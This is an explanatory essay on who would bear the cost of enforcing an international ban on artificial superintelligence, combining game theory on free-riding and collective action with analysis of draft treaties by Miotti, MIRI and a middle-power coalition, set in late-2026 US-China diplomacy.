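# Who pays to enforce an international ban on advanced AI: free-riding and collective enforcement of treaties

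## What enforcing a treaty against a state involves

A treaty is a binding agreement between states. Enforcing one means penalizing a state that breaks it or physically stopping the breach, and the states that do this normally bear the expense themselves. This matters for proposals to ban artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Every state would benefit if a ban held, including those that had done nothing to uphold it, but only the states that chose to confront a violator would bear the expense of doing so. Economists and political scientists have studied the same problem in sanctions, arms control and environmental agreements, and most of what anyone can say about enforcing an AI ban comes from those cases.

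Governments can enforce national law against people and companies. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill that US legislators Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, proposes a federal agency that would supervise the destruction of any forbidden system. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty". Nothing comparable exists between states, because nobody can imprison a government or dissolve it by court order. The closest equivalent is the United Nations Security Council, which can order all UN members to apply sanctions and can authorise military action. But any of its five permanent members can veto such a decision, and the Council has no customs officers or air force of its own, so it relies on national governments, which may not provide them.

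### Compliance, verification and enforcement

Compliance is conduct that matches the treaty. A state may comply simply because the rule suits it, without being threatened. Many countries without nuclear weapons, for example, have never wanted them. Verification is finding out whether a state complies, through inspections, satellite images, customs records or espionage. Enforcement is what other states do about a violation once they know of it.

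Sanctions can come long after a violation is found, as they did with Iran's nuclear programme. In September 2005 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the body that inspects civil nuclear sites, found that Iran had breached its inspection agreement. The board had no power to punish Iran, but it could report the matter to the Security Council, and did so in February 2006. The Council first imposed sanctions that December, fifteen months after the finding. Individual governments then had to enforce them by stopping shipments and freezing accounts.

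States can know about a breach and still do little to remedy it. North Korea has tested nuclear weapons six times since 2006, so other governments know without inspections that it has them. Conversely, the United States and its partners invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. Better verification makes acting on a false accusation less likely, and it probably makes hesitant governments more willing to act, but it does not determine which of them will.

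### The ladder of measures, and what each costs the enforcer

The mildest response is to withdraw benefits of the treaty, such as a vote, technical help, shared data or a trade privilege. This costs little money, but it risks losing the violator's remaining cooperation, since a state that no longer gets anything from an agreement has less reason to admit inspectors or to stay in. Withholding information works badly against a state that has already stopped sharing its own. War on the Rocks (2026), a security-affairs outlet, reports that in 2023 Russia announced it would no longer share data on its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. The other participants could withhold their own data in return, but they would still lack Russia's.

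Under export controls, the enforcing state forbids its firms to sell the target something it needs, and those firms lose the sales. Over time, the target also starts making the product itself, which weakens the control. American limits on AI chips for China serve US competitive and security aims rather than a treaty, but controls enforcing a treaty would work the same way. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened those limits, including for overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The most advanced chip that China may still buy under licence is Nvidia's H200. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese buyers were ordering few of them while China built up its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind".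 If he is right about the gap, the controls will remain effective for years, though American sellers are already losing the market.

Trade and financial sanctions reach further. The state that imposes them, called the sender, stops trading with the target, lending to it or handling its payments. The sender's importers pay more for substitutes, its exporters lose customers to rivals in countries that did not join, and the target may retaliate. The size of these losses depends mostly on the size of the target. Cutting off North Korea costs most economies very little, but cutting off the United States or China, where the leading AI developers are, would cost far more. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that those two countries agreed a US$30 billion tariff-reduction framework in 2026 and have a trade truce that runs to 10 January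 2027. Either government would have to risk such arrangements to punish the other.

Sabotage, including cyberattack, damages the banned programme directly. The enforcing state uses up access and techniques that may have taken it years to acquire, and it risks a similar attack in return. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, spread beyond its target, and security researchers then published how it worked.

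Using force kills people, costs money, and exposes the attacker to retaliation from the target and sometimes to conflict with a third state. War on the Rocks mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in spring 2026, during an American military operation against Iran. A state that attacks a violator with nuclear weapons could lose more than it was trying to protect. International law also restricts the more coercive measures, and a state that ignores those limits does some damage to its reputation and alliances.

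The number of states that have to take part falls fairly steadily from the bottom of the ladder to the top. Export controls and sanctions leak unless most of the alternative suppliers and customers join, and they spread the cost over many firms in many countries. One capable state can carry out an airstrike alone, but it then bears most of the consequences. "Ladder" is still a loose term, because cost does not rise steadily with each step. A broad financial embargo on a large economy could easily cost the states imposing it more than one covert operation would.

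### Public goods and free-riding

Economists call something a public good if nobody can keep others from enjoying it and one party's enjoyment does not use it up. For example, if residents of a block of flats agree to take turns cleaning a shared staircase, they can all use the clean stairs, whoever cleaned them. A resident who skips a turn and still uses the clean stairs is free-riding, which means benefiting without contributing.

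Suppose the residents of a building take turns cleaning the stairs, and the others notice that one of them has skipped a turn. Somebody has to confront him, and may then live beside an unfriendly neighbour for years. Another resident, who has never missed a turn, stays indoors and hopes that somebody else will do it. Following a rule while leaving others to punish those who break it is called second-order free-riding. It arises because confronting the rule-breaker is also a public good. If it works, the whole building gets clean stairs again, and the person who confronted him benefits no more than anyone else.

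Nuclear weapons create a similar pattern among states. When a government abandons a weapons programme, every country within range of its missiles is safer, including those that put no pressure on it. A state that builds a bomb while its neighbours keep their promises not to is free-riding on their restraint. A state that has no bomb and wants none, but keeps buying the violator's coal while others refuse it, has kept its own promises about weapons but left others to punish the violator.

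States rarely benefit equally from enforcement. A neighbour within missile range gains much more from disarmament than a country on another continent, and a state that gains enough will sometimes pay for enforcement by itself. States may therefore punish violations despite the incentive to free-ride, but that incentive is a reason to expect less punishment than they would jointly want, and arguments over who should supply it.

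### What an AI ban would prohibit

An AI ban is an international agreement that prohibits developing ASI. Developers cannot reliably predict what a system will be able to do before they train it, so proposals usually restrict the inputs: large training runs (in which a system learns from data), the specialised chips that perform them, and some kinds of research. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version of the American bill would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new department had rules in place, and the head of the department would adjust that figure every year. The bill's permanent prohibition is based on capability instead. Sanders and Casar count a system as superintelligent if it can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, a lower bar than being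 substantially better at all of them. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that regulators would have to decide when improvement across many capabilities becomes unacceptable. Under a treaty, states would have to agree on that judgement before they could call anyone a violator, and a government reluctant to punish could always dispute it.

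Supporters of a ban think ASI would endanger everyone wherever it was built, and that a single violator could therefore leave the world roughly where it would have been with no ban. Greenhouse gases are different, because one country's emissions add to the total without cancelling other countries' cuts. Restraint by everyone else may even increase the reward for breaking the ban, because the one state still developing ASI would have no competitor. Compensation can settle a tariff dispute years later, but punishment would achieve nothing once someone had built an uncontrollable system. These arguments assume that ASI would escape control or give its owner overwhelming power. A government that doubts this will see a violation only as a rival's commercial or military lead, and will do less to stop it.

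### The diplomatic position in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no treaty bans ASI. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have only begun talks. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI in September, within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit closed without a formal AI agreement. The two governments did announce a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, with another round by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, refers to a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The American text calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", but the Trump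 administration uses that term for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the two sides were negotiating about ASI.

War on the Rocks points out that neither arrangement restrains AI development in either country or has any verification or enforcement mechanism. It classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, and compares them with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. It also doubts that much more is possible for now. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and the great powers show little interest in new arms control.

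Bessent described a modest purpose for the talks in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (11 November 2026). He expected the two countries to share testing methods and alert each other directly to serious incidents while continuing to compete. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert.

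Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. According to China's official account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, 2026), Xi called on both countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent said the next day that the presidents had also agreed that humans should take part in any major military decision involving AI. VOA, the US government-funded broadcaster, reported that no written statement from the meeting contains that understanding. In any case, it would govern how armed forces use AI and leave both countries free to develop ASI.

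It is unclear whether the promised November round of the dialogue took place. In early December, a fourth Trump–Xi meeting of the year was days away. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) also lists UN reform, nuclear risk reduction, energy supplies and the jurisdiction of international courts, but not AI, as the subjects of a joint statement by the American, Chinese and Russian leaders.

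Pressure for an actual ban comes from outside the executive. Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, called on governments to act in a TIME essay, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026). The Sanders–Casar bill, which some employees of leading AI companies endorsed, would make it US policy to use international agreements and export controls to prevent artificial superintelligence anywhere in the world. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) gave the bill "long odds" when Republicans controlled Congress, but they have since suffered losses in the November midterm elections. Both versions of the bill went to committee, and Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat who helped introduce it, wants her party to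 take up a ban on the first day.

The Trump administration opposes international controls on AI. In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected a "globalist scheme" to rein in AI (Revell, 2026, *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech*). He repeated the point to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on the day he met Xi. His usual reason is that global governance could hold the United States back in its race with China (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*). One report points the other way. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Fox News reported that Trump said he had discussed AI with Xi and that both wanted regulations. Rules that each government wrote and applied at home would fit both remarks, and would not oblige either country to act against the other.

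## What draft AI agreements ask of the states that enforce them

Governments have not begun to negotiate a ban on ASI, but private researchers have drafted several. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed forbidding AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ computing operations to develop. Members would take "appropriate measures" to enforce the limit, a phrase that commits them to very little. They would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council and settle disputes by negotiation. Miotti left the creation of an international agency to later talks and included no sanctions or budget.

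Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, dealt with enforcement in much more detail. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, was published in conference proceedings in July 2026. They proposed a coalition led by the United States and China, which would have the same limit of 10²⁴ operations and would monitor every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a version with different institutions. It is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that artificial superintelligence would cause human extinction.

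Another draft is for middle powers, countries that can neither win a race to ASI nor make the superpowers stop. eva b, who presented it with co-authors on the forum LessWrong, wants these countries to form a coalition without waiting for the United States or China.

| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues | eva b and co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds a breach | Members, which report suspicions to the Security Council | Members' intelligence services, inspectors and whistleblowers | A separate verification system, which could be MIRI's |
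| Who decides | Nobody in particular; members negotiate | The United States and China, by consensus (website version: a 15-seat council, by majority) | The agreement itself, which fixes red lines and penalties in advance |
| Who must or may act | Every member must take "appropriate measures" | Any member may act, including by force; the rest must assist or stay out of the way | All members must apply the penalties; in extreme cases members may claim self-defence |
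| Who pays | Not specified | The United States and China pay the regular budget (website version: all members do); whoever enforces bears the cost of doing so | Members collectively |
| Who is shielded from reprisal | Nobody | A member that uses force or sabotage, but only against reprisals by other members | Joint action is meant to spread retaliation over all members |

### Looking for violations

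Under the MIRI agreement, states do much of the work of detecting violations themselves. They watch one another with satellites, intercepted signals and other intelligence, and can give what they find to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert staff. The technical body must share all its information with the United States and China, which also run their own verification efforts, but other members have no such guarantee. In the website version, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would have the agency give every member enough information to judge the case when it decides that a declared training run breaks the treaty. A government asked to give up trade with a violator would presumably want to see that evidence first.

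Any member can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body, approves the visit, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Countries outside the agreement haven't promised to admit inspectors, so finding a secret project there mostly requires espionage. Under Article X, members are "encouraged, but not obligated" to help find such projects.

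Scher and colleagues defend this choice. They argue that giving the technical body a self-sufficient intelligence service would be unprecedented, and that it seems unnecessary because ASI would be a grave security threat, which already gives all members a strong incentive to look for it. This is convincing for the United States and China, which would not rely on each other's reports, but less so for a country like Portugal. Portugal would be safer if somebody discovered a secret project abroad, but it would be just as safe if the United States discovered it. Portugal's own intelligence service would rarely make the difference, so the country has little reason to do the surveillance itself.

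### From a suspicion to a ruling

Under Article XI, a member that suspects another of a violation notifies the accused, the head of the technical body and the Executive Council. The accused then has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The procedure is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation. In its note on the article, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that even five days may be too long.

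If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the accuser can take the matter to the Executive Council. The Council initially consists of the United States and China, and it can find a violation only if both agree. In the website version, the Council consists of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected members, and it decides most questions by majority. Scher and colleagues hope the procedure is fast enough for members to wait for a ruling before they use force. But Article XI sets deadlines for the accused, and the Council has no deadline for its decision.

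When MIRI's Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, restrict the violator's AI activities or tell it to give up hardware. It can also "call for sanctions" and recommend forcible action, but Article XI does not oblige any member to respond. The Council under the Chemical Weapons Convention can likewise only recommend sanctions, though it can also take a case to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. MIRI's Council could do the same, but a binding order to impose sanctions would then depend on the Security Council, where any permanent member could veto it.

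### Permission to use force

Article XII covers Protective Actions, the draft's name for last-resort measures against ASI development, including cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A member with credible evidence of an attempt to build ASI "may undertake" such actions, whether or not the state responsible has joined the agreement. It does not need the Council's prior approval. Its actions must be necessary and proportionate, and it must say publicly what it is attacking and on what conditions it will stop. It may not annex territory or use the threat as a pretext for changing the other country's government.

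Under Article XII, states should use force only after milder measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, except in an emergency. The article permits enforcement but does not require it of any member, even in the form of sanctions. MIRI's *Summary* explains that members have no obligation to enforce the ban on countries outside the agreement.

Members do have a weaker duty under Article I to assist "reasonable measures" against development in non-member countries, or at least not to impede them. A government can therefore comply by not interfering. Selling a violator goods that others had cut off would presumably count as impeding the measures, although Article I leaves this unclear. The duty refers only to development in non-member countries, so it does not cover measures against a member that cheats.

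Article II makes enforcement easier by treating any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to create ASI. An enforcer still has to prove that the training took place, but not what the developers intended.

The ban on reprisals further reduces the risk of acting. Suppose the United States destroys an illegal data centre in another member country. That country and its allies inside the agreement have promised not to treat a measured Protective Action as aggression or answer it with sanctions. If they retaliated anyway, they would be breaking the agreement. Without the promise, the United States would have to expect retaliation from several governments at once.

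However, countries outside the agreement, which are a main concern of the draft, have promised nothing. A member under attack could also deny that the action was necessary or proportionate. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, and if it finds against the enforcer, it can call for sanctions on the enforcer instead. Under Article XII of the version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, the Council also reports to a conference of all members.

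The ban on reprisals does not protect states that impose sanctions, because Article XII lists sanctions among the steps to try before Protective Actions, so they are not Protective Actions themselves. A member that stopped trading with a violator could face retaliatory tariffs that would not break this rule. The gap may be an oversight, but it matters because many more countries can impose sanctions than can destroy a guarded data centre. A revised draft could easily extend the protection to sanctions.

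### Leaving the agreement

A state can withdraw from the MIRI agreement on 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Miotti used almost the same withdrawal clause, with six months' notice. MIRI's Article XV adds that the departing state must first hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. The state can still be subject to Protective Actions after it leaves. Article XV in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same conditions but puts the agency alone in charge of the removal, while the newer MIRI agreement also involves members of the Executive Council.

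A government that wants to build ASI may keep its chips. The draft then relies on other states being willing to use force or sanctions, as it would against any other violator. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and mention North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

They also describe stronger arrangements that they left out. The United States and China could install switches that would let either permanently shut down the other's chip clusters. Every new chip could require regular approval from several countries, which would stop approving the chips of a state that withdrew. Important AI infrastructure could also be kept in third countries, where the hosts could confiscate it. All of these would take money and a good deal of trust to set up. Once in place, they would make stopping a violator much cheaper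 than an embargo or an airstrike would, and fewer governments would have to be willing to act when a breach occurred.

### What MIRI says about cost

MIRI recognises that even countries that never try to build ASI impose a cost on members by staying outside the agreement, because members have to monitor them. The burden is greatest at the start, when there are many outsiders to watch and few members to share the work. Small countries may hesitate to join because monitoring would be expensive relative to their economies and they have less intelligence capacity. MIRI wants the founding members to do much of the early monitoring, and wealthier members to give poorer ones technical help and share their costs.

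Under the MIRI agreement, only members of the Executive Council pay for the regular budget, in proportions they decide among themselves. Monitoring non-members is voluntary, so a small country could join without paying for the budget or the monitoring. This removes much of its reason to hesitate, but lets it free-ride. The United States and China would have to decide that a larger membership was worth the expense. The version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website would instead require all members to pay on a scale derived from the UN's, with a minimum and a maximum contribution.

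Joining would still cost something. Members must find and monitor their own chips, set up an agency to police AI research at home, offer asylum to foreign whistleblowers, and deny AI chips to countries outside the agreement. This last duty is the closest the draft comes to compulsory enforcement against outsiders, and its cost would fall very unevenly. American firms design most of the chips, a Taiwanese company makes almost all of them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory. These economies would lose customers, while most countries have no such exports to give up. MIRI recommends help for low-income members, but that would not reach wealthy exporters such as the Netherlands.

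To attract outsiders, MIRI proposes giving members access to the coalition's computers for beneficial uses and banning imports of AI services from countries that stay out. The import ban would protect members' firms from competitors that avoid the cost of complying. But customers in member countries would lose those services and might pay more for substitutes.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a wartime alliance to explain why governments would accept such costs. The Second World War took more than 40% of US annual economic output at its peak, and rivals such as the United States and the Soviet Union fought on the same side because they faced a common enemy. MIRI expects stopping ASI to be far cheaper. The comparison is good evidence that states can make large sacrifices together, but it gives little indication of how they would divide the cost. MIRI considers it plausible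 that either Washington or Beijing would be fairly sure that ASI would kill everyone, while the other would merely have enough doubt to hesitate and the remaining governments would range from supportive to hostile. In that case, the more frightened superpower would probably end up paying the most, and the other governments would know this.

### Penalties in unison

The middle-power agreement would take away much of its members' discretion by defining red lines for AI development and attaching a countermeasure to each in advance. As a country crossed more dangerous lines, members would "escalate in unison" from stricter export controls to targeted sanctions, then to broad embargoes and finally to complete economic isolation. The agreement would take effect only once members had a fifth of the world's economic output and population, so that no small group had to confront a superpower early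 on.

A fixed schedule of penalties removes one opportunity to free-ride. When each government decides for itself, the first to impose sanctions takes the greatest risk, and the rest can wait to see how the target reacts. If all must act on the same day, nobody has to go first. The threat is also clearer because the target knows the penalties in advance. Members must still recognise quickly that someone has crossed a red line, and for that the proposal would rely on a separate verification system, such as the monitoring and research rules in Articles IV to IX of the MIRI agreement.

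Acting together is also meant to spread retaliation across the coalition. Suppose twenty countries of similar size penalise the United States, and Washington responds with tariffs that cost them $20 billion a year in total. If the losses fell evenly, each country would lose $1 billion a year. But Washington could instead impose most of the tariffs on one country, offer to lift them as soon as that country left the coalition, and then do the same to the next.

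A critic raised this objection in the online discussion of the proposal, pointing out that the United States has many ways to press middle powers individually and make early defection attractive. One of the authors agreed that this was a good point, said the first version had not dealt with it, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. The author added that the coalition would ultimately need governments that were deeply convinced of the danger. Countries with superficial motives might be easy to lure away, but it would be much harder to tempt a government that believed an all-powerful United States would end its independence even if ASI went well.

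The suggested penalties are also open to free-riding. If Washington persuades Canada to leave, the remaining members have to punish Canada, lose trade with it and perhaps attract further American pressure, so each would prefer that the others did the punishing. Strong belief in the danger is a better safeguard than penalties, because a government that expects ASI to destroy its country has a reason to resist a trade offer that a mildly worried government would accept. But the coalition then depends on beliefs that the agreement cannot create and that must survive changes of government in many countries.

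The critic also doubted that economic pressure would work in time. If American or Chinese leaders thought ASI was two to five years away, they might accept enormous losses for a chance at decisive advantage. The author replied that sanctions could still slow their programmes and give middle powers time to prepare military deterrence. Members would then be paying for both sanctions and armaments. The proposal allows members to treat extremely dangerous AI development as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence, but it does not commit any particular country to using force.

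### What remains voluntary or unfunded

Both of the more detailed drafts leave the use of force to states that volunteer. The MIRI agreement also leaves sanctions and intelligence work in non-member countries to volunteers. Article III provides a regular budget for the coalition's institutions, but no compensation fund for states that enforce the ban. If Japan stopped trading with a violator and Japanese carmakers lost sales there, Japan would have no claim under that article on members that kept trading. A country that carried out an airstrike would also have to pay for its own aircraft and its defence against a counterattack. MIRI's cost-sharing proposal is mainly meant to get poorer countries to join, and it does not specify who would reimburse a government for confronting a violator on everyone's behalf.

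## Why each state prefers that others do the enforcing

Suppose a country outside the MIRI agreement starts training an ASI, and several members could each stop it with a cyberattack. The agreement allows any of them to act but doesn't require it, so each would prefer that another did. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses such situations using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In its model, identical players each decide once, without knowing what the others have chosen. Real governments differ, and they deal with each other repeatedly, which can make them more willing to act, but the reason for waiting is easiest to see in the simple case.

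### When one state is enough

Every state gains b if at least one state enforces the ban, and nothing otherwise. A state that enforces it loses c, which is less than b. If a state expects no others to enforce the ban, it should do so itself, since b − c is greater than zero. If it expects another state to enforce the ban, it should stay out and keep the whole of b.

The model has several equilibria, meaning combinations of choices in which no state could do better by changing only its own choice. In some of them, one state attacks and the others do not. If France is sure to attack, Germany would gain nothing by attacking too. France, knowing that no other state will attack, would lose b − c by calling off its attack. This arrangement stops the violator with the smallest total loss, because only one state bears the burden of attacking. But any other state could take France's place, and every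 state would rather leave the attack to another. Governments can discuss who should attack, but each has a reason to insist that it will not.

If states cannot agree on who will enforce the ban, there is also an equilibrium in which each state acts with some probability. The probability can represent the uncertainty of other governments, which often cannot predict what a state will do even though it does not decide on military operations at random.

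Let q be the probability that a state stays out. Acting gives the state b − c for certain. Staying out gives it b unless all n − 1 other states also stay out, which happens with probability q^(n−1), so staying out is worth b × (1 − q^(n−1)) on average. A state will choose between the two at random only if they are worth the same, which means q^(n−1) = c/b. Each state therefore stays out with probability (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), and all n states stay out with probability (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

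For example, suppose stopping the violator is worth $100 billion to each state and the attack would cost $20 billion, so c/b is 0.2.

| Number of states | Chance that a given state acts | Chance that nobody acts | Chance that two or more act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 64% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% | 53% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 51% |

As the group grows, each state becomes so much less likely to act that the risk of nobody acting rises toward 20%, the ratio of cost to benefit. The states also waste money, since about half the time two or more of them pay for a job that one could have done. On average, each state ends up with $80 billion regardless of the group's size. *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) notes this result for the general case. Each state would have had the same amount if it had carried out the attack itself, so the chance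 to free-ride has made nobody better off.

The chance that nobody acts depends more on the cost of acting than on the number of states. If the attack cost $90 billion instead of $20 billion, perhaps because the violator could retaliate, that chance would be 81% with two states and 89% with ten.

These percentages are not forecasts. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), laboratory experiments support the model's prediction that each person acts less often in a larger group, but usually not its prediction that larger groups fail more often. The model also leaves out any wish to be the one who acts. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) found such a wish in a sizeable minority of subjects. A government might have it too, if it wanted prestige or control over the operation.

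### When several states must act together

An embargo by one country rarely stops anyone. *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) analyses a game in which a group gets a benefit only if at least k of its members contribute. Diekmann's dilemma is the case in which k is 1.

Once k, the number of states needed for enforcement to work, is 2 or more, "nobody acts" becomes an equilibrium. Suppose an embargo works only if six states join, and joining costs each of them $20 billion. A state that joined alone would pay $20 billion without stopping the violator, so each state does better to stay out if it expects the others to. All of them could want the embargo and still not start one. This cannot happen in the volunteer's dilemma, where one state is enough and a state that expected no help would act by itself.

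An embargo by exactly six states is an equilibrium too. Each of the six stays in because the embargo would collapse if it left. A seventh state would pay to join without changing the outcome, and if seven had joined, any one of them could leave and the embargo would still succeed. A state's decision therefore depends on whether it expects to be pivotal, meaning that the embargo succeeds if it joins and fails if it does not. With a benefit of $100 billion and a cost of $20 billion, joining is worthwhile only if the chance of being pivotal is at least 20%.

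A state is pivotal when exactly k − 1 of the other n − 1 states join. If each joins with probability p, the chance of this is C(n−1, k−1) × p^(k−1) × (1−p)^(n−k), where C(n−1, k−1) is the number of ways to choose k − 1 states from n − 1. The chance is low when the others are very unlikely to join, because the embargo will fail whatever the state does, and also when they are very likely to join, because it will succeed without the state.

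Nöldeke and Peña work through the case of four states when two are enough, again with a cost of a fifth of the benefit. A state's chance of being pivotal is then 20% at two values of p, about 8% and about 69%. If every state joins with probability 69%, the embargo succeeds 91% of the time. At 8% it succeeds only 3% of the time, and the situation is unstable. If the others became slightly more likely to join, joining would become worthwhile for everyone and p would climb towards 69%. If they became slightly less likely to join, p would fall to zero. States with the same interests can therefore end up with a strong embargo or none, depending on what each expects of the others.

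Nöldeke and Peña also prove that the best of these equilibria gets worse as states are added, if the required number stays the same. When six states must join, their formula gives a 97% chance of success with seven states, about 47% with 22, and zero with 23. In a group of 23, however likely each of the other 22 states is to join, the chance that exactly five of them do is below 20%, which is too low to justify the cost of joining. If joining cost less than about 17.5% of the benefit, some chance of success would remain in a group of any size.

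This result depends on the strong assumptions that the states are identical, know one another's costs and cannot assign roles. A real coalition can name its six members, which restores the equilibrium in which each is pivotal. When states know only their own costs and benefits, the effect of group size is less clear. Nöldeke and Peña cite a version of the volunteer's dilemma in which larger groups may succeed more often or less often, but their members are always better off. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, find that when members have such private information, organising the group can substantially improve its chances of success.

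Part of the risk of joining an embargo is that it may then fail. Palfrey and Rosenthal considered a version in which contributors get their money back if too few others contribute, and found that refunds raise the expected number of contributors. The middle-power draft's entry threshold does something similar, because sanctions cost a signatory nothing until enough other countries have joined. Each country still has a reason to hope that others will make up the number, and a threshold does not guarantee that they will. In an experiment reported in *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods* (Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran, 2010), groups often failed to coordinate even when contributors could get refunds.

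Once sanctions have begun, a state cannot recover the contracts its firms lose. If governments join one after another, each can decide that too few have joined so far to make joining worthwhile. Battaglini and Palfrey show in *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers* that, in groups of limited size, a process like this always has some chance of stopping short of the required number.

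### When states have different amounts at stake

Inequality among states can solve the volunteer's dilemma. *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2018) uses the dilemma to model the punishment of people who break social norms, where one person's intervention is enough. In the model, one member of the group loses less by punishing than the others do. Theory supports the obvious expectation that this "strong" member will act and the others will leave it to them. If everyone knows who is strongest, nobody has to discuss who should act, and the size of the group no longer matters.

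There is still an equilibrium in which every state acts with some probability, but in it, oddly, the state with less to gain from acting is more likely to act. Suppose acting would cost the United States a fifth of its benefit and Canada half of its benefit. The United States would be indifferent between acting and staying out only if Canada stayed out with probability 20%, and Canada would be indifferent only if the United States stayed out with probability 50%. So Canada would act 80% of the time and the United States only 50%. Przepiorka and Diekmann do not think people would behave like this for long, because the equilibrium is unstable. Small departures from it grow until one state does all the enforcing. In their stable equilibrium, that state is the strong one.

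Mancur Olson made the more general argument in his 1965 book, *The Logic of Collective Action*. He thought that larger groups would fall further short of their common interest, but that one member of a small group might gain enough from a collective good to supply it alone. Olson later called the usual result the "exploitation of the great by the small" in his dictionary entry *collective action* (2008). In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Olson and Zeckhauser applied the idea to NATO, whose members all benefit if their combined forces deter an attack.

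Their argument applies to anything that states can supply in varying amounts, such as listening posts that watch for secret data centres. Suppose each post costs $2.5 billion and benefits both the United States and Japan, whoever builds it. The first three posts are worth $6 billion, $4 billion and $2 billion to the United States, and half as much to Japan. Alone, the United States would build two posts and Japan would build one. Together they still get only two, because once the United States has built its two, a third would be worth just $1 billion to Japan. Japan gets a third of the total benefit and pays nothing. The third post would be worth $3 billion to the two countries together, more than it costs, but neither will build it alone.

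Olson and Zeckhauser tested the prediction on NATO members' 1964 defence spending. The United States spent 9% of its national income on defence, Germany 5.5%, Belgium 3.7% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across the 14 members with armed forces, larger economies tended to spend a larger share, but the relationship was moderate (a rank correlation of 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match) and the sample was small and covered only one year. Portugal, one of the smallest economies, spent 7.7%, more than any other member except the United States.

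Olson and Zeckhauser qualify their theory by noting that a state will contribute more if it also gets something for itself. They use the example of Portugal, which was fighting an independence movement in Angola that had nothing to do with NATO. This can happen even among allies who distrust each other, since each may want a larger army in case they fall out. The competitive aims behind American chip controls on China similarly give the United States a private reason to act. A state with such a reason needs less persuading, but it will also choose the measures that suit its own aims.

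A second exception is closer to MIRI's comparison of its coalition to a wartime alliance. In a war for survival, a country may spend everything it can on defence regardless of what its allies do. Olson and Zeckhauser note that Britain did not reduce its war effort between 1941 and 1944, although American mobilisation gave it more and more free protection. So if governments feared ASI as much as Britain feared defeat, they might share the burden more evenly. Even then, each state would do less than the group would want, because it would still count only its own benefit from further effort.

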